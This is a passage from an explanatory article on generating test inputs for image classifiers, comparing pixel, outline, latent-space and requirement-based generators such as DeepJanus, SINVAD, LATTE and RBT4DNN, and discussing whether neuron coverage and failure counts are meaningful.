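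All the searching happens during training. Afterwards, the generator can alter 1,000 images in less than a hundredth of a second without querying the classifier, whereas a method that optimised each image separately took more than three hours. But the trained generator produces only one change per image and target class, so it cannot try another if that one fails. In the digit experiments, no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

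AdvGAN needs the classifier's gradients during training. If these are unavailable, Xiao and colleagues train a copy of the classifier on its outputs and attack the copy. A copy trained only on ordinary images can behave differently from the original on altered ones. When they kept updating the copy with the classifier's outputs for altered images, the attack's success rate against one digit classifier rose from 30.7 to 93.4 percent.

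### Redrawing the digit

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) looked for the places where a network's answers turn from right to wrong. Their generator, DeepJanus, converts a digit into an outline of smooth curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and control points that set its shape. DeepJanus then moves one of these points by a random amount and redraws the digit at 28 by 28 pixels.

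The program works on pairs of images, starting with two copies of a correctly classified seed, one of them slightly altered. For each image it computes *e*, the network's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other. This number is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. For the pair *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> the program minimises

$$f_2 = \begin{cases} e(x_1)\,e(x_2) & \text{if this is positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

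A pair with *e* values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09, so the search favours the second. The score drops to −1 when the model classifies one image correctly and the other incorrectly. If it misclassifies both, the product is positive again, so the search tends not to go far past the boundary. Another score favours pairs whose images are similar to each other but different from the pairs already found.

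For digits, Riccio and Tonella started each run with 100 images of fives and stopped after 4,000 rounds. DeepJanus needs the network's output scores but not its gradients. It cannot produce noise, blur or a dirty background, because it reduces the seed image to an outline and redraws it with clean edges. It also moves only the outline's existing points.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) edits digits in the same way but organises the search around features that people can name. It arranges images on a map whose axes might be boldness and discontinuity, meaning gaps in the strokes. Each cell holds the image on which the network has failed most clearly or come closest to failing. The program picks an occupied cell at random, moves a point in its image and measures the features of the result. The new image goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty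 or its current image is further from failure. The program repeats these steps until it reaches a preset limit.

The program cannot directly make a digit bolder. It makes an edit, then uses a formula to measure whether the digit became bolder. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared such formulas with people's ratings of the same images. The correlation was 0.90 for discontinuity, 0.43 for rotation and 0.05 for smoothness, so the smoothness formula measured almost nothing that people saw. The map also shows little about how common failures are, because each cell keeps only one image, however many the search produced. A cell may be empty because no such digit exists or because the search never reached it.

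### Whether the label survives

Nobody labels the altered images, so these programs all assume that the seed's label still applies, but for different reasons. DeepXplore's lighting rule relies on the fact that a dimmer photograph of a car still shows a car. DLFuzz relies on changes too small to see, and the DLFuzz paper reports that a check of all 366 failures it found turned up no changed identities. AdvGAN uses a discriminator to compare altered images with real ones from the seed's class. DeepJanus relies on slightly edited curves still looking like handwriting.

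Keeping an altered image true to its original label conflicts with finding failures. Xie and colleagues observe that very small changes have little chance of exposing a failure, while large changes expose more failures, but ones that are more likely to be meaningless. A tester who allows larger changes therefore measures a lower accuracy on the test suite and has less reason to trust that figure.

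Limiting pixel changes also doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. Eight white pixels, about 1 percent of an MNIST image, may be enough to close the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. DeepHunter's exception for changes to a few pixels could let such an image through. Rotation is safe only at small angles, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

The assumption that an altered image keeps its seed's label is weakest when the network is good and the search continues until the network's answer changes. Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on two classifiers of handwritten digits that had the same design but different accuracies on the MNIST test images, 84.34 percent and 99.11 percent. In their example, the weaker classifier failed on digits that were very similar to the seeds and still clearly fives. The search had to distort the digits much further to make the stronger one fail. The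 top of one 5 closed into a loop, so it could be read as a 9, and another image did not look like any digit. Counting these two images as failures would penalise the better classifier for images that have no clear right answer.

Riccio and Tonella use this to judge quality. A classifier passes their check if it starts to fail only where people can no longer read the digit. But someone has to look at the images to find out where that happens, so the method no longer avoids human labelling.

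### Neuron coverage as a guide

Programmers who test ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, because a test cannot expose a bug in a line that never runs. This is not much help with a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every image. In *DeepXplore*, ten random images were enough to run every line, but they activated at most 34 percent of the neurons in any network. Neuron coverage was meant to be the equivalent measure for networks. For a suite *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*, it is

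$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

where out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for image *x*. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all *x*", which would require a neuron to be active on every image, but the accompanying text makes clear that one image is enough.

*DeepXplore* gives the example of an imaginary network that tells faces from cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to red, and the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car. Random tests would rarely include a clown, and neuron coverage would not reveal the omission because it counts neurons one at a time. An ordinary face and a red car together activate both neurons, so adding the clown would not raise the score for those neurons.

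Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage for unaltered images on eight networks. It averaged 85.6 percent with a threshold of 0 and 1.2 percent with a threshold of 0.75.

Later measures divide a neuron's behaviour more finely. K-multisection coverage, for example, splits the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many the test suite reaches. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter with six coverage measures. On ResNet-20, the search guided by plain neuron coverage found no errors, while searches guided by the other five each found between 6,100 and 7,900. Plain neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, so the program kept no new images to build on. Every later image was only one change away from an existing batch, which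 was rarely enough to cause an error.

More coverage did not reliably bring more errors. On LeNet-5, test generation guided by k-multisection coverage raised that coverage from 20.6 to 78.4 percent and produced about 700 errors. Generation guided by neuron coverage produced about 2,900 errors, though it raised neuron coverage only from 58.0 to 70.8 percent.

### Does higher coverage mean a better suite?

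Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard attacks, which change an image slightly to cause an error, and added a term that rewards even activity across the neurons of a layer. They varied the weight of this term to produce 2,095 suites of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage. They calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of successful attacks for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds.

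Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and both came from the same network and attack. Another 33 were negative. As the weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65 to 35 percent. Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural images.

Some of that fall probably occurs because the attack has to meet two objectives at once, not because high coverage is harmful. The result is still relevant to DeepXplore and DLFuzz, which also add a coverage term to their objective. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless. They warn against making it the goal of test generation.

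Part of the case for coverage is the argument in *DeepXplore* that a generator should not be judged by how many failures it finds. It can turn one failure into many by making tiny further changes, and all of them may have the same cause. Coverage is supposed to make the failures more varied. In each of three runs with 2,000 digit seeds, adding the coverage term reduced the number of failures but increased their average distance from their seeds. In the first run, the number of failures fell from 871 to 776 and the average distance rose from 237.9 to 283.3.

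The argument about counting is sound, but the experiment does not show that coverage produced more varied kinds of failure. The experiment allowed only lighting changes, so a greater distance from the seed means only that the images became brighter or darker.

Later evidence is mixed on whether neuron coverage reflects the variety of a test suite, and mostly negative on whether it helps find errors. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers on these methods. They report that neuron coverage rises with the number of classes in a suite, especially when there are few, although a tester with labelled seeds can count the classes directly. In a 2019 experiment they describe, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the error rate on natural images. High-coverage suites had seemed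 effective mainly because their makers had filled them with deliberate attacks. Other studies in the survey found that coverage was only weakly related to robustness, and that generators using gradients to cause errors found more errors than generators guided by coverage.

Defenders of coverage can reply more convincingly that neuron coverage was only the first attempt. Surprise coverage measures how much the network's internal response to an image differs from its responses to the training data. The survey describes a 2024 comparison by Yan and colleagues in which, among test suites of equal size, surprise coverage rose with the share of attack images, while measures based on neuron outputs did not. Coverage can also help choose which unlabelled images people should label first, but the results conflict. Wang and colleagues found that a version of surprise coverage revealed errors earlier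 than measures of the network's uncertainty did, but Weiss and colleagues had found an uncertainty measure better overall.

In their survey, Guo and colleagues seriously doubt that coverage is a good sign of thorough testing, and conclude that its effect on test generation needs more study. They recommend measures tied to the purpose of the test, such as whether a suite includes inputs on which the model has low confidence. Most of their evidence comes from older convolutional image networks. Fifty of the 89 papers used a version of LeNet, and few tested the transformer networks behind current language models.

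## Generators that search a learned space of images

Programs that edit pixels or outlines can make only the kinds of change their designers wrote into them. A generative model instead learns from example images how such images vary. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image that resembles its training data. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. A tester can alter a code and generate a new image from it, so one small change to the code may slant a digit, thicken its strokes and open a loop at the same time.

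### Three kinds of generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training aims to make the decoder reproduce the original image and to make the codes follow a standard normal distribution, in which most numbers lie near zero. The encoder's output also includes some randomness during training, so the decoder has to produce similar images from neighbouring codes.

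This smoothness makes it possible to blend images. Write *E* for the encoder and *D* for the decoder. A blend of the images *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, with a share *t* of the second, is

$$x_t = D\big((1-t)\,E(x_0) + t\,E(x_1)\big)$$

In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) compared blending the codes of two digit images with averaging their pixels. Averaging the pixels mixed the digits unnaturally, while blending the codes gave intermediate shapes that still looked somewhat like digits.

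A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random numbers into an image, but it has no encoder. As in AdvGAN, training pushes the generator towards images that a discriminator classifies as real. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so a tester can request an image of a 5. The tester usually starts from an image the GAN has just made and labels it with the requested class. That label is correct only if the GAN drew that class. GANs often produce more realistic images than VAEs, but they are harder to train and sometimes produce only a few kinds of image.

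A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to an image in many small steps until almost nothing else is left, and a network learns to reverse those steps. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Stable Diffusion, a well-known diffusion model, also takes a text description of the desired image. It removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels.

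The term "latent space" is less clear for these models. According to *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025), it can refer to the starting noise, the numerical representation of the text or the compressed picture. Maryam and colleagues compared all three kinds of model. For Stable Diffusion, they altered the noisy vector it starts from. The table shows their set-up for handwritten digits.

| Model | Starting point | Numbers in the code | Time per image |
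|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Code of an MNIST test image | 400 | 0.27 ms |
| Conditional GAN | Random numbers and a class label | 100 | 0.7 ms |
| Stable Diffusion | Random noise and a text prompt | 16,384 | 961 ms |

Stable Diffusion's latent code has about 21 times as many numbers as an MNIST image has pixels, so a latent space is not always compact. It is still useful for testing because a random code is far more likely to produce a plausible image than random pixels are.

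The choice of generator also affects which seeds a tester can use, because a search has to start from an image that the classifier gets right. For digits, the classifier gave the expected answer on 99 of 100 starting images from the VAE, 99 from the GAN and 87 from Stable Diffusion. Maryam and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion did worse because its original training used colour images. For teddy bears from ImageNet, the numbers were 14 for the VAE, 85 for the GAN and 87 for Stable Diffusion. Because the VAE generates most teddy bears badly, the tester has only a small and probably unusual set of seeds.

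### A genetic search, step by step

Maryam and colleagues ran the same genetic algorithm with every model. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, discards the worst, and combines and alters the rest to make new ones. This one needs the classifier's output scores but not its weights or gradients.

The search starts from a seed code *z* whose image has a known label. If the classifier gets that image wrong, the program discards the seed. Otherwise it makes 25 altered copies of the code by mutation:

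$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \varepsilon \cdot \delta$$

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each number in the code, and δ is the step size. Mutation therefore changes every number in the code a little.

The generative model turns the 25 codes into images, and the classifier scores them. Write *s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) for the softmax score of class *i* on image *x*, and *c* for the expected class. The fitness of the image is

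$$f(x) = s_c(x) - \max_{i \neq c} s_i(x)$$

DeepJanus uses the same quantity, which turns negative when the classifier chooses another class. Lower values are better for the search, even though the quantity is called "fitness".

If any image has a negative fitness, the program returns the image with the lowest fitness and stops. Otherwise it keeps the ten codes with the lowest fitness and makes 15 new ones. For each new code, it picks two of the ten at random, cuts both at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other, an operation called crossover. It then mutates the new code and clamps any number outside the range observed during the generative model's training to the edge of that range. The ten old codes and the 15 new ones form the next population. The search stops after 250 rounds if no image has a negative fitness.

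If the best fitness is the same as in the previous round, the program doubles the step size δ, because larger changes may move the search out of a place where small ones no longer help. When the best fitness changes, δ returns to its initial value.

#### A small example

In a simple example, each code has only two numbers, the seed image is a 4, and the initial step is 0.1. The table shows five of the codes that such a search might produce.

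| Code | Values | Score for "4" | Score for "9" | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Mutant A | (0.35, 0.06) | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Mutant B | (0.17, 0.30) | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Child of A and B | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Later child | (0.50, 0.64) | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 |

For mutant A, the random numbers were 1.5 and −0.4. Multiplied by 0.1, they change the seed by 0.15 and −0.04. Mutant B comes from the seed in the same way, with random numbers −0.3 and 2.0.

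Both mutants survive the first selection. Crossover takes 0.35 from A and 0.30 from B, and mutation then adds 0.05 and 0.10, which gives (0.40, 0.40). The classifier still labels the image "4", but the lead of "4" over "9" has fallen from 0.92 to 0.56.

Suppose no code in the next round does better than 0.56, so the step doubles to 0.2. Crossover combines the 0.40 from the best code with a 0.42 from another survivor, and mutation adds 0.10 and 0.22. The classifier gives the new image 0.48 for "4" and 0.50 for "9", so the fitness is negative and the search ends. The program treats the image as still showing a 4, so it reports a failure.

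#### What the initial step changes

Maryam and colleagues set the initial step to either a ten-thousandth or a thousandth of the range of values in the codes. With the VAE and digits, searches took an average of 245 rounds with the smaller step and 63 with the larger one, counting each failed search as 250 rounds. Even a tiny improvement resets the step, so a search that begins with very small steps can progress slowly until it runs out of rounds. This may be why searches with the smaller step failed for 95 of the 99 seeds. These failures therefore do not show that the classifier is robust around the seeds.

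The generative model also affects how much searching is practical. A full search generates 25 images in each of 250 rounds, or 6,250 in all. At the speeds in the first table, generating them one by one would take less than two seconds with the VAE and about 100 minutes with Stable Diffusion.

### Other ways to search

#### SINVAD

SINVAD uses a VAE and has two search methods. The simpler one is a hill climb over the numbers in the latent code. It adds random noise to one number, decodes the result, keeps the change if the image scores better, and moves on to the next number.

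Kang and colleagues used this method to look for images with a chosen level of surprise, the quantity on which surprise coverage is based. They searched once over codes and once over pixels. Both searches reached about the same score, but the one over codes ended with a digit-like image and the one over pixels with something close to static.

For images near a class boundary, SINVAD uses a genetic algorithm with a different fitness. Write *x*<sub>0</sub> for the seed image and *h* for the classifier's prediction. The program minimises

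$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } h(x) = h(x_0) \\ \|E(x) - E(x_0)\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This search gives an image a score of infinity if the prediction hasn't changed. Once the prediction has changed, an image scores better the closer its code is to the seed's code. The program starts by adding fairly large random changes to the seed's code, so that some of the images may already have a different prediction, and then works back towards the seed. It therefore approaches the boundary from the side where the prediction is wrong, unlike the search by Maryam and colleagues, which approaches from the side where it is correct. If none of the first images changes the prediction, they all score infinity, and the program has no way to rank them by how close they came to changing it.

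*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, a longer account of the method by Kang, Feldt and Yoo, gives the remaining details. When progress stalls, the program multiplies the mutation size by 0.7, whereas Maryam and colleagues double theirs. Smaller steps make sense here because the goal is to get as close to the seed as possible. The program also resets randomly chosen numbers in each new code to their values in the seed, which removes changes that were not needed to cause the misclassification.

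The search often fails when the tester requires a particular wrong class, but its success rate can reveal training faults that have little effect on held-out accuracy. In the original SINVAD experiments, Kang and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits and found that the search succeeded more often for pairs that the classifier tends to confuse. They then trained several networks on data in which they had mixed up some of the labels for 0 and 1. As the share of mixed labels grew, the success rate for these two digits rose early, while the error rate on ordinary test images rose noticeably only once the share was large.

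#### Feature Perturbations

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) describes Feature Perturbations, a method that changes an image while a generative model is producing it. The method uses BigGAN, a conditional GAN for photographs. The early layers of BigGAN's 18-layer generator mostly determine high-level features such as an object's shape and position, while later layers have more effect on materials, edges and colours.

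The program first asks BigGAN for an image of a chosen class, which serves as a labelled seed. It then generates the image again from the same random numbers but adds a small change to the output of each of the first six layers. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is layer *i*, *o* is its input and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the change, the layer now outputs

$$g_i'(o) = g_i(o) + p_i$$

The later layers process the altered values as usual, so they can adapt the details to a new shape or position. The changes start at zero, and the program uses the classifier's gradient to adjust them until the classifier gives a wrong answer. It limits the total size of the changes. It can also require a particular wrong class and a minimum lead over the other classes, so that it doesn't report near-ties.

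*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the method, scales the changes because neurons differ in how strongly they affect the final image. Without adequate scaling, too many images would no longer be recognisable as their original class.

This method is well suited to finding shortcuts. Dunn and colleagues give the example of a network that should distinguish castles from palaces but relies on whether the sky is cloudy. A generator that may change each pixel only slightly cannot make a clear sky cloudy, so it would miss the fault. When the researchers deliberately built such faults into networks, Feature Perturbations detected them, but the existing methods they tried did not.

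#### Mimicry

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) presents Mimicry, a program that uses the classifier's uncertainty to choose how to change an image. Mimicry generates a seed image and looks up the class with the second-highest score. If the seed is a 5 and the second-highest class is "6", Mimicry generates a 6 and mixes its features into the 5.

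It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN in which a first network converts the random numbers into a code with several layers. In the version that they used, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. Mimicry mixes the seed's code *w*<sub>0</sub> with the other image's code *w<sub>g</sub>*:

$$w' = \kappa\,w_0 + (1-\kappa)\,w_g$$

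The weight κ can differ from layer to layer. A 5 could take on half of the 6's shape, for instance, and keep all of its own texture. An optimiser adjusts the weights to make the scores for the two classes as equal as possible. For scores *s<sub>a</sub>* and *s<sub>b</sub>* it minimises

$$\frac{|s_a - s_b|}{s_a + s_b}$$

Scores of 0.55 and 0.40 give 0.16, and scores of 0.49 and 0.48 give 0.01. A second objective favours combinations of weights that differ from earlier ones. The rival class can change during the search if another boundary is closer.

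Mimicry searches for images on which the classifier's scores for two classes are tied, so the classifier may label the resulting image correctly or incorrectly. Accuracy on a suite of such images depends largely on which side of the tie each search happened to end on, so it is a poor measure of how often the classifier fails on clear images.

Weissl and colleagues also measured how often a search strayed from its target boundary, using the share of images for which the seed's class was no longer among the classifier's top two. On MNIST, this share was 0 percent for Mimicry and 1 percent for SINVAD. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it was 7 percent for Mimicry and 59 percent for SINVAD. Controlling the direction of the search therefore matters much more for photographs than for simple digits, although the quality of the two generative models may account for some of the difference.

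#### CIT4DNN

The programs above search near one seed at a time. CIT4DNN uses no seeds and tries to cover the latent space systematically. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, borrows the idea from combinatorial testing, in which engineers check combinations of a program's settings.

For MNIST, Dola used a VAE whose codes have nine meaningful numbers and divided the range of each number into 20 intervals of equal probability. Trying every combination would take 20<sup>9</sup> images, or about 512 billion. CIT4DNN instead covers every combination of intervals for each set of three numbers. There are 84 such sets with 8,000 combinations each, or 672,000 in all. Each image covers 84 of these combinations, so about 8,000 images could in theory be enough. CIT4DNN used about 14,700 to cover the common part of the latent space.

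A tester can also direct CIT4DNN to rare images. When a code consists of nine numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, most codes lie at a distance of around 3 from the centre, and codes much closer or farther away are rare. CIT4DNN restricts the search to a chosen range of rarity and leaves out combinations that cannot occur there. If the code it draws for a combination lies outside the range, it calculates another one that fits.

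Random sampling is a poor way to reach this region. When Dola tested the rarest part, a random generator produced 1.5 billion codes in an hour, but only 158,000 were rare enough, and those covered 88 percent of the required combinations. CIT4DNN covered every combination with 16,100 images in 74 seconds.

The images have no seed labels, so the oracle compares two networks and reports a failure when they disagree. For digits, test suites of similar size produced about four times as many disagreements in the rarest region as in the common one. But rarity here is measured by the VAE. Its decoder was trained on few images with such rare codes, so some of the extra disagreements may come from badly drawn digits.

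#### LATTE

LATTE, from Duan and colleagues, dispenses with the search altogether. It encodes a seed and a real image of another class, called an anchor, and takes one step along the straight line between their codes. The program divides the line into ten equal parts and by default goes to the third mark. If *k* is the number of parts, the new code is

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{seed}} + \frac{k}{10}\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}})$$

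LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, a VAE whose codes consist of entries from a fixed codebook (here, 512 entries). The point on the line is a new code whose parts are usually not codebook entries, so LATTE replaces each part with the closest entry before decoding. This keeps the code near patterns that the decoder has learned to draw. Pairing one seed with thousands of anchors gives thousands of directions, which LATTE can process together because no image depends on the result for another.

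This also means that the classifier under test has little influence on the images. LATTE uses it to determine which seeds are usable, then does not use it again until the images are finished. CIT4DNN does not use it at all while generating images. A tester could therefore give several networks the same images and compare their scores, which SINVAD does not allow.

#### Tuning the generative model itself

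HyNeA, a more recent program, attaches an extra network to a diffusion model to modify its noise-removal steps, instead of altering the code. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, explain that altering or mixing codes often leaves visible artefacts in the image. The extra network has no effect at first. HyNeA generates an image from random noise, checks the classifier's output and uses gradients to adjust the extra network until the classifier gives the desired wrong answer. It repeats this tuning for every test image, so it needs no collection of example failures, but passing the gradients through all the noise-removal steps takes a lot of memory.

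### Crossing the boundary without changing the class

A latent search can turn a 4 into a real 9, because the generative model can generate both. This makes the failure count harder to interpret. Suppose a program moves from a 4 towards a 9, the classifier changes its answer 40 percent of the way along, and most people change theirs at 50 percent. An image at 30 percent causes no failure. An image at 45 percent is a true failure, because the classifier answers "9" while most people still see a 4. At 70 percent, the classifier and most people agree on "9", but the program still records a failure because the seed was a 4.

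The step length at which an image crosses the classifier's boundary differs from seed to seed, and so does the length at which people change their minds about what the image shows. As a program takes longer steps, more images cross the boundary and the failure count rises. More images also pass the point where people change their minds, so the number of true failures eventually falls. A tester therefore cannot use the failure count alone to decide how far to go.

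LATTE gives the most direct evidence of this trade-off. Duan and colleagues varied the step from one to five tenths of the way to the anchor. The failure count rose with the step but began to level off at three or four tenths, while the generated images continued to diverge from their seeds. They measured this difference by comparing the images' representations in a separate vision network. For digits, it was about 0.11 at three tenths and 0.29 at five tenths. Beyond five tenths, the images increasingly resembled the anchor.

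They chose 0.3 as a compromise. But a small difference in representation, like a small change in pixels, may still change the label.

#### Why accurate classifiers make this harder

Kang and colleagues argue that SINVAD should be expected to produce ambiguous images. A search over pixels can add a pattern of noise that misleads the classifier while the digit remains obvious to people. A search that produces only realistic images cannot add such noise. If the classifier also does well on realistic images, the main way left to confuse it is to produce an ambiguous one. In their study, people found SINVAD's images more ambiguous than images from two pixel-based attacks.

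The argument depends on the classifier doing well on all realistic images, and high validation accuracy does not show that it does. A classifier that fails on barred sevens will misread clear, realistic digits. A latent search could find those digits only if the generative model had learned to draw barred sevens, which is less likely when they are rare in its training data.

#### Attempts to keep the label

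Some designs try to keep the class fixed by giving a conditional GAN the seed's label throughout the search, or by giving Stable Diffusion the prompt. Maryam and colleagues found that clamping, which keeps the codes within a familiar range, was essential for producing valid images. They found no clear evidence that a larger initial step harmed validity or label preservation.

This does not contradict the results for LATTE, where the step determines how far the image ends up from its seed. In the genetic search, the initial step mainly affects how quickly the program reaches the classifier's boundary, and the program stops at the first misclassified image whichever step it uses. The evidence for digits is also limited, because with the smaller step the VAE produced only four misclassified images and the GAN only eight.

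Limiting the total change is another safeguard. With the limit that Dunn and colleagues used for Feature Perturbations, people judged that about 80 percent of the generated tests had kept their label. A stricter limit would increase this share, but finding each test would take more computation.

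## Tests built from written requirements

Most of the generators described so far start from an image and search for a change that makes the network fail. RBT4DNN, by Mozumder and colleagues, does not search for failures. It generates images from a requirement written by the tester, such as "if the digit is a 7 and is very thick, then label as 7". The "if" clause, or precondition, determines which images the program generates, and the "then" clause, or postcondition, is the oracle.

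Write *p*(*x*) for "image *x* meets the precondition", *h*(*x*) for the network's output and *q* for the postcondition. The network satisfies the requirement if

$$p(x) \Rightarrow q(h(x)) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

No test suite can check every image, so RBT4DNN samples images that should meet *p* and reports the share for which *q* holds. For the rule about 7s, this share estimates the network's accuracy on the digits that meet *p*.

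Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices have to trace each test to a requirement. This is difficult for image networks because nobody can define "a car in the same lane" as a formula over pixels. RBT4DNN avoids the problem by learning from labelled examples what such scenes look like.

### From a sentence to a test suite

The first step is to label the training images with the terms that appear in the requirements. For digits, an existing program measures thickness, slant and height, and Mozumder and colleagues divided each range of values into terms such as "very thick". For portraits, a model that answers questions about images answers a yes-or-no question about each term. For street scenes, another program lists the objects and how they are related. For example, if the camera car is in lane 1 and a second car is in lane 2, which is to the left of lane 1, the second car gets the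 label "in the lane to the left".

RBT4DNN then keeps only the images whose labels meet the precondition and captions each one with the precondition. It uses these pairs to fine-tune Flux, a diffusion model with 12 billion weights that turns text into images. The fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, so a few hundred images can be enough. Each requirement gets its own fine-tuned generator. For digits, training one took an average of 52 minutes on a single graphics processor.

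The program creates each test image by giving the generator the precondition as a prompt, along with new random noise. It then runs the network on the image and checks the output against the postcondition. As with LATTE, a tester can use the same images for several networks.

Prompting Flux without fine-tuning worked less well. Its street scenes included cars driving the wrong way, and the camera height changed. For very thick 7s, fine-tuning reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 0.308 to 0.039. Fine-tuning made little difference for faces, probably because Flux's training data already included so many of them.

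Mozumder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each term to check whether the generated images met their preconditions. Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9 percent of the images met them. The average for driving was 82.3 percent. DeepHyperion, which cannot be directed to produce a thick digit, rarely produced images that met the preconditions.

These percentages depend on labels that contain errors. The classifier for wavy hair was right on only 70.8 percent of its test images. The researchers looked at ten portraits that people had labeled as showing glasses and wavy hair but that this classifier had helped to reject. One person wore no glasses, and four did not have wavy hair.

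### Very thick sevens

In the digit experiment, Mozumder and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a more modern design than LeNet, with a validation accuracy of 99.49 percent. They randomly selected six combinations of a digit and a feature that are rare in MNIST, for instance appearing in less than 1 percent of the images. The combinations were a very short 2 or 0, a very thick 3 or 7, a 9 that leans far to the left and a 6 that leans far to the right. They generated 1,000 tests for each requirement and repeated this ten times.

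About 97 percent of the tests passed for five of the requirements, but fewer than 90 percent passed for very thick 7s. These 7s are so rare that they barely affect the validation accuracy.

With 1,000 generated tests, the margin of error for a rate near 90 percent is about 2 percentage points, much smaller than it would be with the few very thick 7s in the held-out data. But that margin covers only the random choice of images from one generator. The generator learned from fewer than 300 real examples, and if it draws thick 7s in an unusual way, all ten repetitions have the same flaw. Mozumder and colleagues found that the generated and real images had a similar mix of labelled features, but this comparison cannot detect differences in unlabelled features.

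### Faces, animals and traffic

The face experiment tested a network that detects eyeglasses and had a validation accuracy of 90.34 percent. All six requirements concerned people wearing glasses who also had another feature, such as black hair or a hat. The researchers trained one set of generators on images labelled by people and another on images labelled by the question-answering model. With both sets, the pass rate was below 90 percent for people with brown hair and for people in hats. It was also below 90 percent for people with moustaches and for bald people, but only with the model's labels. Both sets tested the same network, so two of the four low scores depended on whether people or the model had labelled the generators' training images.

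Low scores are also less surprising here than for digits, because the network is wrong on almost a tenth of ordinary portraits. Mozumder and colleagues thought from the failing images that gender might play a part, but they based this on a handful of examples.

On ImageNet, three networks with validation accuracies between 85.4 and 87.1 percent passed between 93.7 and 99.5 percent of the suite's tests. The tests were easier than the usual classification task. If an animal has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, any of the 59 bird classes counts as correct, so a network that mistakes one bird for another still passes.

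Insects had the lowest pass rate. When all three networks failed on the same image, they often answered "daisy" or "cardoon", and one such image showed a moth sitting on a daisy. Each network can give only one answer, and "daisy" is a reasonable description of that picture. Other failures occurred in only one network, which tended to label insects as ticks.

The driving network receives a picture from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. Mozumder and colleagues derived seven requirements from Virginia's traffic law and made them weaker than the law. For example, the law forbids following another vehicle too closely, but the requirement is only that the network must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. They argue that 10 metres is less than any following distance allowed by the state's two-, three- or four-second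 rule, so any violation of the requirement also violates the law.

This is true only above 18 kilometres per hour, the speed at which a car covers 10 metres in two seconds. In slower traffic, a car can be closer than 10 metres and still obey the two-second rule. A car that pulls away gently in a queue would fail the test without breaking the law, and a single picture does not show how fast the car is moving.

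The network had no failures on two of the four steering requirements and a pass rate of 99.7 percent on the other two. Its pass rate was below 90 percent on all three speed requirements.

### What the failing images showed

A failed test reveals a fault in the network only if the image meets the precondition and the requirement is sensible. Several of the researchers independently examined 30 failing images from each of the ten cases with a pass rate below 90 percent. They agreed that all 300 images looked realistic and disagreed about the precondition for only 1.7 percent of them. In most cases, a large majority of the images met the precondition.

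From these samples they estimated a false-positive rate. If *s* is the share of tests that pass and *m* is the share of sampled failures that meet the precondition, the estimate is

$$\text{false-positive rate} = (1-m)(1-s)$$

False failures made up less than 11.5 percent of all tests in every case. The share of reported failures that were real could still be small, because when few tests fail, this rate is low even if every failure is false.

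One driving requirement stated that the network must accelerate if its lane has a green light and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in that lane. The network failed 11.3 percent of the tests, but all 30 sampled failures had a vehicle within 10 metres, so none met the precondition. The network was right not to accelerate in those pictures, and the same behaviour would have passed the requirement about following distance. Because none of the sampled failures were valid, the false-positive rate was also 11.3 percent.

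Mozumder and colleagues suspected that the generator had not learned the distance, which is hard even for people to judge from a picture. Its training images included roads with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. When the researchers removed those images and retrained the generator, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image also did not meet the precondition.

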